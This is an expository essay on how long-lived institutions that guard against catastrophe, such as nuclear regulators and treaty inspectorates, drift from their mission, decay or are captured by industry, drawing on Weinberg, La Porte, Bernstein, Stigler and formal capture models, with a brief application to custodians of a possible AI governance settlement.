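# Mission drift and decay in long-lived institutions that guard against catastrophe

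## Why guarding against rare disasters is hard to sustain

A guardian institution is a body whose main task is to prevent a rare, very large harm over a long period. Examples include nuclear regulators, the inspectorates that police arms treaties, and the laboratories that look after nuclear weapons. A guardian can fail even while it keeps its name and budget, either because its actual goals gradually change (mission drift) or because it loses the will or ability to do its job (decay).

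### Weinberg's bargain

The best-known statement of the problem comes from the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who helped design the first large plutonium-producing reactors during the Second World War and directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 1955 to 1973. In "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy" (*Science*, 1972), he wrote that nuclear engineers had made a Faustian bargain with society. They offered an almost inexhaustible source of energy in the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it burns. In return they asked for "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that nobody was used to. Weinberg (1996), in *社会制度と原子力(その2)* ("Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy, Part 2"), repeated the passage more than twenty years after he had first delivered it as a lecture. Irving Spiewak, in his *Preface* to a volume of essays in Weinberg's honour, counted him among the first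 to see that nuclear power needs stable institutions, and noted that people had used and misused the phrase "Faustian bargain" ever since.

Harvey Brooks, in the 1972 lecture *Technology and Values*, took Weinberg's bargain to be about waste. Reprocessing leaves residues that people must keep out of the living world for thousands of years, and Brooks asked how anyone could guarantee the integrity of the administrations that would watch over them. Weinberg's own later writing was more concerned with working reactors, which nobody can leave unattended. His 1979 essay *Nuclear Energy* called waste a nuisance with many solutions. A reactor produces about two cubic metres of the dangerous kind a year, and after roughly a thousand years that material is no more hazardous than the uranium it came from. A large working reactor holds about 15 billion curies of radioactivity, and Weinberg observed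 in *Beyond the Technological Fix* (1978) that this will be just as true in 500 years.

The two readings require different guardians. Later generations mostly need to leave a buried canister alone, but they must supply competent engineers every year for as long as there are reactors to run.

Advocates of molten-salt reactors, a liquid-fuelled design that Oak Ridge developed under Weinberg, have argued that better engineering could cancel the bargain. Weinberg had some sympathy with this view, and his later institute studied inherently safe reactors. But in 1978 he judged that improved technology would only soften the side effects of nuclear energy, and that a permanent institutional framework would probably be necessary too. He wanted this framework to have "a sort of immortality", and his model was the Dutch dikes, which dedicated professionals have maintained for about a thousand years.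 He conceded that no one can guarantee such permanence, but he drew comfort from cathedrals, universities and Buddhist temples, which occupy hallowed places and have outlasted many governments. He proposed to give nuclear power hallowed places too. His *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future* sketches some 100 permanent American sites with ten reactors each, where perhaps 200,000 people would live close to the hazard and develop the professional pride that goes with it.

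These examples prove less than he wanted. They include only survivors, not the abbeys and academies that vanished. A cathedral that has stood for eight centuries also shows only that a building and a community can last, not that an institution can perform a technical task to a fixed standard for that long. The dikes are a better case, but as Brooks pointed out, they have a special advantage. Everyone sees the water when a dike fails, and nobody needs scientific training to recognize the hazard, whereas people do with radioactive waste.

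In *Alvin M. Weinberg*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, Roberto and Nestor (2014) write that Weinberg's worries about reactor safety brought him into growing conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which paid for most of his laboratory's work, and with the chairman of the powerful congressional committee on atomic energy. Late in 1972, the year of the *Science* article, he learned that he would be replaced. Roberto and Nestor do not say that the conflict led to his replacement.

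### Constancy and inertia

In 1996 the political scientists Todd La Porte and Ann Keller called what Weinberg was asking for "institutional constancy." In *Institutional Strain and Precarious Values in Meeting Future Nuclear Challenges* (1998), a study of the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, La Porte defined it as "the faithful adherence to a mission and its operational imperatives" while the social and institutional surroundings change. He thought that for nuclear materials this had to last at least 50 to 100 years and perhaps centuries, over many generations of staff.

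La Porte's definition of constancy allows an institution to change its technology and structure, and expects it to where necessary, as long as the changes keep to the spirit of the original commitment. The Low Countries are sinking, for example, so the Dutch have to keep building their dikes higher. If a crew kept the dikes exactly as its grandparents left them, the country would eventually flood. Constancy therefore differs from inertia, in which an institution keeps its habits but lets its mission slip. This distinction is hard to apply, because a change of rules may be faithful adaptation or the first step of drift, and both sides in a dispute over it will appeal to the founders' intentions.

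La Porte and Keller hold that constancy requires both will and capacity. Will means that the people with authority over the institution, both inside it and above it, keep wanting the mission done and keep paying for it. Capacity is what La Porte called the organizational infrastructure of constancy, which he and Keller broke down into a longer list of conditions. An institution can have the will without enough capacity. At Los Alamos, La Porte did not question the resolve of the laboratory or the Department of Energy, but he found thin staffing in important areas and a near scarcity of radiation control technicians in some of the labs. Commitment can also lapse because the body that made it has gone bankrupt. Weinberg asked whether a reactor whose owner went bankrupt after an accident would still get the resources needed to keep it from causing damage, and he wanted some way to keep responsibility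 for it from lapsing.

### Why trial and error fails

Most organisations stay competent because they can learn from their failures. Weinberg used air travel as an example. Around 1960 the Swedish engineer Bo Lindstrom calculated that if traffic kept growing and the accident rate per mile stayed the same, there would be several serious crashes a day by about 2000. That did not happen, because flying became far safer per mile. Crashes were frequent enough to learn from, and each did little enough damage that the industry survived to apply the lesson. An institution that guards against catastrophe cannot count on its failures being that frequent or that limited.

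Feedback on efforts to prevent rare disasters comes late. In 1975 a study led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, 100 reactors would have one meltdown every 200 years on average, and 10,000 reactors would have one every two years. Before 1979 the light-water reactors of the non-communist world, together with those of the US Navy, had run for about 1,500 reactor-years without a meltdown. Weinberg was "comfortable with the record", and thought it came close to vindicating the pessimistic end of Rasmussen's range, 1 in 2,000.

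Such a record proves little. If the yearly chance of a meltdown is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* reactor-years without a meltdown is roughly e^(−*pn*). At 1 in 2,000, the chance of 1,500 clean reactor-years is about 47 percent. At 1 in 1,000, twice the pessimistic figure, it is still 22 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the clean record ruled out only rates higher than about 1 in 500. Supporting Rasmussen's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 with the same confidence would take about 60,000 clean reactor-years, or six centuries for a fleet of 100 reactors. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after closed valves and operators' mistakes that, as far as Weinberg could tell, the study did not cover.

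One error may also be the last, which leaves no chance to learn from it. A reactor regulator can learn some of its lessons from accidents that do limited harm, but a body that guards against nuclear war cannot expect to. At Three Mile Island, the containment mostly held and no member of the public suffered bodily harm. Weinberg even thought the accident might save his industry, because it woke up the managers of the electricity companies. But an error that kills no one can still end an enterprise. Weinberg doubted that nuclear power would survive a Three Mile Island every few years, since television "converts an accident anywhere into an accident everywhere".

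The obvious substitute for learning from disasters is to learn from small errors before they grow, but this works only if people report mistakes, including their own. La Porte interviewed more than 110 people in and around Los Alamos and rated the plutonium division from 1 to 5 on the traits of organisations that run hazardous operations with very few failures. He gave it a 5 for its sense of mission but a 2 for rewarding staff who discover and report errors, and found that staff expected punishment instead. He offered the ratings as hypotheses, but the pattern is believable. The division had always had a sense of purpose, and its managers, like most managers, found it unnatural to thank someone for reporting a mistake.

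Success is also hard to recognize because it looks like nothing happening. Weinberg noted that fission does harm only when the system fails, whereas a coal plant emits carbon dioxide even when it works perfectly. A decade without an accident could therefore mean that the regulator was vigilant, that it was careless but lucky, or that the hazard was small all along. Anyone looking for savings can choose the last explanation. La Porte feared this at Los Alamos, where the sponsors who set the budget might be unable to judge the consequences of their decisions and had little political incentive to find out.

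One partial remedy is to make failure obvious. Weinberg wanted international inspectors to live at the large nuclear sites. A government that meant to take weapons material from its power plants would almost surely have to expel them first, which would reveal its intention, much as Egypt's expulsion of United Nations observers from the Sinai signalled that it meant to go to war. This gives a nuclear inspectorate some of the visible warning that the Dutch get from water, but it does nothing about slow decay inside the inspectorate.

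Finally, many of those who would bear the harm are not yet born, so they cannot vote, complain to a regulator or sue one. Economic discounting also gives less weight to harm that falls on them. Brooks calculated that at a discount rate of 7 percent, a planner would spend no more than one dollar now to prevent about thirty dollars of damage in fifty years. Over a century, the ratio is close to 870 to one. Brooks objected that this calculation assumes later generations will be able to repair what they inherit or find a substitute for it. But he also noted that if no alternative to fission proved workable, a generation that refused it for the sake of later ones would leave them short of energy, so concern for future people does not by itself give a guardian enough reason to refuse a technology.

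### The guardians, and a possible new one

Most of the evidence on how well institutions that guard against catastrophe keep working over time comes from a few organizations. One is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has worked from Vienna since 1957. It uses accounting, inspection and monitoring, together called safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its Secretariat, the permanent staff under a Director General, carries out the inspections, and its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, decides what to do about the findings.

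The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed and inspected civilian reactors since 1975. The president nominates its five commissioners, and the Senate confirms them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has verified compliance with the treaty banning chemical weapons since 1997 by watching states destroy their stocks and by inspecting chemical plants.

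The three US weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have to keep the country's warheads safe and reliable without test explosions. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees them. Congress set it up in 1999 as a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy.

An AI settlement would be a lasting agreement among states or firms that limits or governs the development of advanced AI, and its custodians would be the bodies that verify, enforce or update it. Some existing AI bodies and proposals already contain parts of one. The custodians might have to last for decades, because an agreement can restrict the building of dangerous systems but cannot make engineers forget how to build them, and computing power that only a few can afford today may be cheap later. A settlement might also be temporary, in force only until researchers could show that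 advanced AI was safe. Weinberg made a similar distinction in his *Outline* between a temporary first phase of nuclear power and the permanent breeder system that would follow. He expected the first phase to be limited and to end by about 2060, so he asked for little beyond steady improvement during it and kept his stringent demands for the breeder system. He thought the first phase would probably pass without a serious meltdown in the United States, but the Three Mile Island accident happened about two years after the *Outline*. The drafters of a temporary AI settlement would have to guess how long it would be needed, and if they guessed a short time, they would be tempted to make its institutions weak.

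Institutions that guard against catastrophe can drift from their mission in several ways. An industry may capture its regulator through money, jobs or simply a shared outlook. One or more governments may take political control of a technical body and use its appointments, funds or findings for their own ends. A new duty may crowd out the old one, or following procedure may replace the purpose the procedure was meant to serve. All of these weaken the will to carry out the mission. Institutions can also lose the ability to carry it out, because experienced people retire and much of what they know was never in the manuals. Excessive caution is harder to recognise as failure because it looks like diligence from outside. Procedures accumulate until the institution can hardly reach a decision, and the public is harmed by missing out on benefits.

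## Do agencies decay simply because they age?

If institutions wear out with age, one that has to guard against catastrophe for a century will probably decay however well its founders design it. Political scientists developed this idea in the 1950s. Their main example was the American independent regulatory commission, a board that oversees an industry with some independence from everyday politics. Its members usually serve staggered terms, with seats for both parties. The NRC is one of these commissions.

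### The life cycle

In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that independent regulatory commissions pass through four stages: gestation, youth, maturity and old age. *The Behavior of Regulatory Commissions* (Zellner, 1974) summarizes what drives each step.

Gestation begins when organized groups press for a law against some abuse. The law they get is usually vague, so the commissioners have to define their own job. They do not know how the courts will treat their first decisions, and they protect themselves with strict, court-like procedures. Nobody presses them to settle on definite goals.

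A young commission has "an aggressive, crusading spirit". The public is still watching, and commissioners who want the public's respect open cases on their own initiative and try new methods.

A commission matures as the public forgets why it wanted one. The commissioners then find it hard to keep their funding unless the regulated industry speaks up for them, and harder still to gain new powers. They spend their energy on budget fights with legislators, and their regulatory work becomes routine.

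By old age, an agency is maintaining the status quo in its industry, with a backlog of work and no money for the staff to clear it. This can go on indefinitely, until legislators replace the agency or, more often, respond to some new evil by giving it more duties and a bigger budget, and the ageing starts again.

In this account, a commission decays because it loses public attention, and age matters only because attention usually fades over time. Public attention creates the commission and protects it while it is young. When that attention fades, the commission comes to depend on the industry. This should worry anyone designing an agency to prevent disasters, because successful prevention gives the public little to notice. But an accident can suddenly revive public attention, whatever the agency's age.

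Three years before Bernstein's book, Samuel Huntington (1952) gave a similar account of a single agency but blamed age less. *The Marasmus of the ICC* examines the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to stop railroads from abusing their monopoly power. Marasmus is a medical term for a gradual wasting of the body. Huntington applied it to an agency that loses political support because it fails to find new supporters as its old ones weaken.

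The first supporters of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) were farmers and merchants who shipped their goods by rail. The railroads and the courts hampered it for two decades. It was strongest in its third decade, after Theodore Roosevelt backed a 1906 law that let it set maximum rates. This fits badly with the idea that agencies start out vigorous and then decline.

After the First World War the commission lost its original supporters. It had ended the worst discrimination, so shippers had less to complain about. Farmers were losing political influence as the country urbanized, and Presidents Harding and Coolidge were unlikely to favour restrictive regulation. The commissioners turned for support to the railroads, whose managers had by then decided to tolerate the commission. In the 1890s the lawyer Richard Olney had predicted that the commission would shield the railroads from public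 anger and from hasty laws against them.

Huntington thought this alliance kept the commission politically healthy for about twenty years. It became a liability when trucks and aircraft took over much of the traffic and the ICC remained a railroad agency. As evidence of decline, he pointed out that the Supreme Court had upheld the commission in about 93 percent of cases between 1936 and 1940 but in only 74 percent between 1946 and 1950. The commission's staff had also shrunk, from about 2,280 in fiscal 1947 to 2,160 in 1950. Both indicators are weak, because the staff cut was only about 5 percent and a commission can lose more cases when the judges change.

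Huntington wanted to move the ICC's regulatory work into the Department of Commerce. In 1953 a critic named Williams objected, and Huntington replied in *The ICC Re-Examined* that Williams had not defended the existence of the ICC as such. Congress kept the ICC until the end of 1995, so if Huntington's diagnosis was right, an agency can decline for more than forty years before it is abolished.

The economist Anthony Downs looked inside the agency for the causes of its ageing. He introduced his theory in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964) and developed it in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). In his theory, some officials are "climbers", who care most about power, income and prestige, and others are "conservers", who care most about convenience and security. A fast-growing bureau attracts climbers because it offers promotions. When growth slows, promotions become scarce and many climbers leave. Those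 who stay grow older together and have more to lose from change, so conservers come to dominate and the bureau becomes rigid.

The immediate cause here is slow growth, which can also affect a young bureau. A bureau that starts to expand again, or replaces many of its staff, should become more flexible. But Downs also held that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. Together, these claims suggest that governments gradually accumulate agencies that are hard to change and hard to remove.

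### Testing the life cycle

For years these theories rested on little systematic evidence. Bernstein himself complained in *The Regulatory Process* (1961) that scholars had scarcely studied how regulatory agencies make policy.

Zellner tested the life-cycle theory on the budgets of Virginia's State Corporation Commission from 1905 to 1971, using budget as a measure of vitality. He assumed that the budget *B* depends on the commission's age *t* as *B* = e^(*b*₀ − *b*₁/*t*). If *b*₁ is positive, the budget climbs quickly at first and then levels off, as Bernstein's account would suggest.

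When age was the only explanatory variable, the pattern appeared. The estimate of *b*₁ was 2.84, with a standard error of 0.68, and age accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the budget. Zellner then added the state's total spending, the assessed value of the regulated firms and the commission's number of duties. The estimate fell to 0.18, with a standard error of 0.25, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The budget had mostly followed the growth of the state and its industries, and age had risen alongside them. New duties, which Bernstein saw as the source of renewal, had no clear effect on the budget either. The study covers one state commission with 34 data points, and money is a poor measure of vigour. But anyone who compares young agencies with old ones could likewise mistake the effects of something else for the effects of age.

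Meier and Plumlee (1978) ran a broader test in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*. They followed eight US regulatory agencies over their entire lives, examining their political support, their relations with the industries they regulated, and their rigidity. Bernstein's theory predicts that all three get worse with age. Meier and Plumlee found that older agencies did not necessarily lose support, and that they became neither more captured nor more rigid.

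This is good evidence against the claim that all agencies decay as they age, since a few clear exceptions are enough to refute it. It is much weaker evidence that decay is rare. If a quarter of all agencies decayed as they aged, a random sample of eight would still include none of them about one time in ten.

Withane (1988), in *A Cycle of Organizational Strategy*, also used data on eight US agencies over time and found a cycle that runs in nearly the opposite direction. The agencies began with defensive strategies, moved to analytical ones and ended with growth strategies. Withane attributed the shifts to conditions inside and around the agencies. These results are evidence against the idea that agencies become sluggish as they age, but they do not rule out mission drift, because an agency can grow by taking on work that crowds out its original task.

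Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, proposed a different explanation, which he called political cycles. Legislators respond to the groups that can reward them on an issue. When a mass movement demands safer products, for instance, legislators create an agency and make sure it serves the movement. But mass movements are unstable, and once this one fades, only the industry still offers rewards, so the agency's policy shifts in the industry's favour. Bernstein's model describes a similar decline, but in Weingast's the decline can be reversed. If voters start to care again, legislators have a reason to revive the agency, however old it is.

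Weingast tested this model against the life cycle theory and the view that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit from the start. All three theories allow for an agency that favours its industry, so finding such an agency doesn't show which theory is right, and he looked at congressional budgets instead. He argued that an agency has to spend more to benefit scattered consumers than to benefit an organized industry, so the money Congress provides should indicate whom it wants the agency to serve. His cases were the regulators of consumer products, workplace safety, trade practices, food and drugs, and nuclear power. The political cycles model best explained every case except food and drugs, which none of the theories explained.

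Weingast called his results tentative, and his data could hardly support a stronger claim. His budget figures cover three years for the Consumer Product Safety Commission and six for the Atomic Energy Commission and its successor, the NRC, which is far too short a time to observe an institution aging. Still, his is the only one of these tests that clearly includes an agency guarding against catastrophe, and the reversal he describes is plausible. The economist David Martimort later built a formal model in which an agency's repeated dealings with an industry make collusion easier over time, but even there the cause is the relationship, not the agency's age.

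### Survival and function

Other researchers have asked the simpler question of how long public bodies last. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that only 15 percent of the US federal agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) points out that Kaufman admitted his sample strongly favoured continuity. It consisted largely of bodies that carried out core state functions, which governments seldom give up.

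Newer agencies have died far more often. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, studied 398 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 227 of them, or 57 percent, no longer existed. They asked when the risk of termination was highest. If Downs was right, the risk should be highest at birth and fall steadily after that.

They instead expected few agencies to be closed in their first year, because politicians learn about an agency mainly from occasional bad news, such as a scandal or a conspicuous failure. Closing an agency is expensive and nearly impossible to undo, so politicians have reason to wait for more evidence before acting. The risk of closure should then rise as evidence builds up against the bad agencies, and later fall because most of the survivors have proved acceptable.

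To test this, Carpenter and Lewis estimated the hazard, which is the rate at which agencies that have survived to a given age are terminated. One of their models has the form

*h*(*t*) = *pk*(*kt*)^(*p*−1) / (1 + (*kt*)^*p*),

where *t* is the agency's age, *k* sets the time scale and *p* sets the shape of the curve. If *p* is 1 or less, the risk falls from the start, as Downs predicted. If *p* is greater than 1, the risk first rises and then falls. The estimate was about 1.35, and the difference from 1 was statistically significant.

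The timing of the peak is less certain. It comes at about five years in the raw data and somewhere between five and twelve in the fitted curves, and Carpenter and Lewis conclude that twelve is the best estimate. When they estimated the risk separately for each year of age, the difference between the first year and the fifth was barely significant at the 10 percent level. The later decline is clearer, so Downs may have been wrong about infancy and roughly right about what follows.

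An agency's risk of termination was more than 60 percent higher when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress, because the two could more easily agree to close it. Agencies created by executive order were also more likely to be terminated than those created by statute.

Boin and colleagues found a similar split among 63 federal bodies set up during Franklin Roosevelt's first term. Nineteen lasted five years or less, while twenty lasted at least fifty, and sixteen still existed in 2007. Few ended in middle age. The bodies created by executive or departmental order, of which there were only eight, lasted 8.5 years on average, compared with 31.3 years for the rest. The researchers concluded that an organization's original design affects its chances of survival, but that the effects change as it ages.

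These figures don't measure how well the surviving agencies did their jobs. Carpenter and Lewis generally counted an agency as terminated when its name, functions and staff had changed, but another agency could take over its work and perhaps do it better. In 1989, for example, after a crisis among savings banks, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board and divided its regulatory duties among other bodies.

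An agency can also outlive much of its purpose. The government created the US Bureau of Mines in the early twentieth century to make mining safer. In 1973 it created a separate agency to regulate and inspect mine safety, but the bureau survived until 1995. That year a new Republican majority in Congress cut off its funds, and more than 1,200 employees lost their jobs.

International organizations, which have no single legislature to close them, also die more often than their reputation suggests. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020) found that more than a third of over 500 intergovernmental organizations founded since 1815 had ceased to exist. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) classified international economic organizations by their level of activity and their progress towards their goals. About half were alive, roughly a tenth were dead, and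 nearly four in ten were "zombies", which kept operating but achieved little of what their members had set them up to do.

A simple count of surviving agencies would include zombies, which still exist but no longer do their job, as successes. This may be the most dangerous condition for an agency that guards against catastrophe, because governments and the public still assume that it is protecting them. If the agency closed, they would at least know that they had to find a replacement.

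### From age to mechanisms

It is unclear how much of this applies to guardians. Sabatier (1977), in *Regulatory Policy-Making*, noted that most case studies of regulators looked at a few decisions within a single agency, so generalizing from them is risky. The studies that cover more agencies rely on crude measures such as budgets and closure dates. Much of the theory also comes from work on economic regulators, such as those that set railroad rates, whose industries gain directly from lenient decisions.

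Bernstein suggested in 1961 that an agency like the Atomic Energy Commission tends to develop interests closely aligned with those of the firms it oversees, because no firm wants to build an unsafe reactor. That might make the capture of safety regulators less harmful than the capture of rate-setting agencies, but also harder to notice, since a regulator and a company that both sincerely want safety can still agree on too little of it.

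The evidence is good enough to conclude that agencies do not decay on a fixed schedule. Age is a poor guide to an agency's condition because it is only a proxy for other factors, such as how closely the public is watching, who defends the budget, and whether ambitious people still want to work there. These can go wrong in an agency's fifth year or its fiftieth, and governments can observe most of them directly.

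## Capture through money, jobs and political pressure

Bernstein and Huntington thought that agencies come to favour their industries once other supporters lose interest. The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often want regulation from the start. His central claim was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018).

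Stigler built on Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, which holds that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups with little at stake. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers one dollar each and brings five firms $20 million each. The totals are equal, but hardly any consumer will spend an afternoon fighting over a dollar, while all five firms will hire lobbyists. Safety rules are similar in that a few plant owners bear most of the cost, while millions of people each get a slightly lower risk.

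Stigler's main examples were state weight limits for trucks and the licensing of occupations, where established businesses can use rules to keep competitors out. The owner of a nuclear plant is more likely to want weaker rules or fewer inspections. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this corrosive capture and think most of the alarm about capture in recent decades has been about this kind.

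### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as an industry repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests, through its own "intent and action". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore describe the public interest specifically enough for evidence to prove the description wrong, and show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. They should also show that the industry acted deliberately to bring about the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

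Much of the older evidence fails this test. Stigler thought researchers should infer a law's real purpose from who gains by it, but almost every law benefits someone. For instance, when large textile firms stopped opposing a federal limit on cotton dust, the economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also last because the public supports it or because American laws are hard to change. They make a similar point about Olney's prediction that the ICC would shield the railroads. It shows only what one railroad lawyer expected, although scholars have quoted it for decades as evidence of capture.

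Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. For an agency that guards against catastrophe, replacement is usually the only sensible choice of the two, because the hazard remains after the agency is gone.

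In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Philip Wallach objects that hardly any case could meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture without controversy. Their best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business, and they concede that the proof is incomplete even in that case.

It can be hard to judge whether an industry has captured its regulator. The Minerals Management Service oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and some of its officials took bribes and lavish gifts from the industry. But Christopher Carrigan, whose study Wallach reviews, found broad public support for the agency's policy of putting energy production first. Its officials could have been corrupt while still carrying out the policy that voters wanted.

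Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof suits a historian working out what went wrong, but it is too strict for deciding whether to reform a guardian institution, because the disaster may happen before the proof is complete.

### The price of an honest report

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, the economists Laffont and Tirole (1988) modelled what it would take to keep an official honest, using a legislature, an agency and a firm. The legislature sets policy but lacks the time and expertise to study the firm, so it relies on the agency's reports. The agency sometimes finds hard evidence about the firm. It can hide this evidence but cannot invent any.

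In Laffont and Tirole's version, the evidence shows that the firm can produce cheaply, and the firm wants to hide this to keep a larger profit. The same reasoning applies if the evidence shows that a plant is dangerous. Let *S* be what the firm gains if the agency keeps quiet, mainly the repairs and lost output it avoids. The firm would spend up to *S* to buy that silence.

Not all of this spending would benefit the official. A bribe carries a risk of prison, and an expensive dinner is worth less to the guest than it costs the host. If each dollar the firm spends is worth *k* dollars to the official, the best offer the firm can make is worth *kS*. The legislature therefore has to make an honest report worth at least *kS* to the official. (Laffont and Tirole write *k* as 1/(1 + *λ*), where *λ* is the extra cost of getting one dollar's worth of benefit to the official.)

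If *S* is $100 million and *k* is 0.5, the reward for reporting the danger has to be at least $50 million. The legislature would pay it only when an official produced evidence, so if one inspection in a hundred did so, the average cost would be $500,000 per inspection. The reward is a transfer from taxpayers to the official, so the cost to society is the economic damage from raising the tax to fund it. Laffont and Tirole put that damage at about 30 cents per dollar of tax in the United States, or about $15 million per reward.

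Still, no legislature is likely to pay a civil servant $50 million for doing the job. A bonus this large would also be unwise, because evidence of danger is often a matter of judgment and the money would encourage false alarms. The model avoids this problem only by assuming that officials cannot invent evidence.

Laffont and Tirole conclude that the legislature should reduce what the firm stands to gain. In their model, it does this by reimbursing more of the firm's actual costs, so that a secret about its efficiency is worth less. A safety regulator could do something similar by having an insurance fund cover $80 million of the loss from a shutdown. That would reduce *S* to $20 million and the necessary reward to $10 million. But a well-insured owner has less reason to prevent the fault. Laffont and Tirole's firm likewise makes less effort to cut its costs when it keeps less of the savings.

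The legislature can also reduce the official's discretion. If the law required every reactor to shut down for inspection on a fixed date, a firm would gain nothing by persuading an official to postpone it. But some sound reactors would stand idle, and a fixed schedule might miss a new kind of fault.

In the autumn of 2001, NRC inspectors worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and prepared an emergency order to shut it down. *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, posted by the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes the agency's inspector general's later finding that senior officials had held the order back, partly because they did not want to hurt the plant's finances. When workers examined the reactor in February 2002, they found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel of its vessel. An earlier fixed date for the inspection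 would have removed the officials' discretion to delay. But nothing in this finding suggests that anyone had paid them, and a reward for honesty might not have helped if they sincerely thought the delay was reasonable.

Laffont and Tirole also found that a group's influence depends on what it wants the agency to do. In their model, an official can help a group only by hiding information. A firm that wants a fault kept secret can therefore gain by corrupting the agency, but neighbours who want it made public cannot. Opposing groups can also want the same information hidden. In one version of the model, a firm wants its costs hidden so that it can earn more, and environmentalists want them hidden because an ill-informed legislature will order less production, which reduces pollution.

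The model's one large gap, which Laffont and Tirole acknowledge, is that its legislature cares only about the general welfare. Real legislators take campaign contributions and worry about jobs in their districts, so a firm can also influence the people who are supposed to supervise the agency.

### How unwritten bargains hold

No court will enforce a firm's promise to reward an official for keeping quiet about a fault. The official could accept favours and then report the fault, or the firm could benefit from the official's silence and never pay. Such a bargain can last only if both sides expect to gain more by continuing it than by cheating.

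Suppose that one side can gain *b* once by breaking the bargain, while keeping it is worth *v* every year from next year on. Let *d* be the discount factor, the present value of a dollar that arrives in a year's time. The future of the bargain is then worth *vd* + *vd*² + *vd*³ and so on, which adds up to *vd*/(1 − *d*). The bargain holds when

*b* ≤ *vd*/(1 − *d*).

If *b* is 5 and *v* is 1, *d* must be at least 5/6, or about 0.83. Someone who discounts the future at 20 percent a year would be only just willing to keep the bargain. A firm that discounts at 5 percent would value its future at 20, four times what it could gain by cheating.

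The chance that the relationship will end also matters. If the official has a one-in-three chance of moving to another post each year, the effective discount factor at 5 percent interest falls to about 0.63. The future is then worth only about 1.7, and the bargain collapses. Frequent staff changes therefore look like a good defence against capture, at least when the bargain depends on two particular people.

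In this simple version, the terms are the same every year, so a bargain that would hold in an agency's twentieth year would also have held in its first. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) models repeated dealings among politicians, a regulator and a firm to explain how capture might develop over time. In this model, how regulation changes and where it ends up depend on how patient each party is and what each knows. The difficulty of striking a secret deal, which Laffont and Tirole took as given, also depends on how the government has designed its regulatory institutions.

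De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, asked why a firm might prefer to offer officials jobs instead of bribes. In their model, which resembles the situation of a safety regulator, a firm wants permission to make a product that may harm other people. An expert at the agency sometimes finds evidence that the product is unsafe, and can hide that evidence. The firm and the government last indefinitely, but each expert leaves after one period.

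An official who leaves an agency cannot punish a firm that breaks its promise of a job in return for leniency. Later officials can refuse to trust the firm, but only if they know how it treated their predecessors. A firm has to hide its bribes, so paying one doesn't show other officials that it keeps its promises. But it can hire a former official openly, and everyone still at the agency sees that a lenient colleague got a well-paid job. The firm can also tell a court that it hired the person for their expertise, which may be true.

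The official and the firm therefore never need to discuss a deal. The official only has to notice who gets hired. This makes wiretaps and whistleblower protection much less useful, because there may be no agreement to uncover. It also weakens the case for relying on staff turnover. If officials leave after three years, each one is soon looking for a job, and the firm still has its reputation when their successors arrive.

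De Chiara and Schwarz find that barring officials from joining the firm only if they reported no danger is usually better than banning all such moves. But when the firm can influence how safe its product is, this rule gives it a reason to invest less in safety, because officials will then find evidence of danger more often and the firm can hire more of them. They also find that a government may prefer experts who are worse at detecting danger, because the firm then has less reason to corrupt them. That might be tolerable when mistakes do little harm, but it would defeat the purpose of an agency that exists to detect a rare danger.

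A firm may be able to capture a regulator without offering a reward. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) describes a regulator that has to pay to study a firm but can get less accurate information from the firm for free. The regulator saves money by passing on the firm's information, and the arrangement sustains itself.

### Donations and nuclear inspections

Firms can also put pressure on a regulator through politicians, who control its budget and can call its leaders before a committee. Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, proposed that companies spend money on politics partly to show regulators how hard they would fight an unwelcome decision. A company can then influence an agency by making its staff expect trouble, without giving them anything.

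Gordon and Hafer built a formal model of this and predicted from it that large political donors would comply less with the rules than smaller donors, and that the agency would nevertheless monitor them less. They also predicted that firms with publicly visible problems would reduce their political spending.

They tested both predictions on the NRC, using data on inspections of 63 privately operated nuclear power plants and political spending by the plants' parent companies. They found strong evidence that large donors complied less and received less monitoring, and more qualified evidence that visible problems led firms to spend less.

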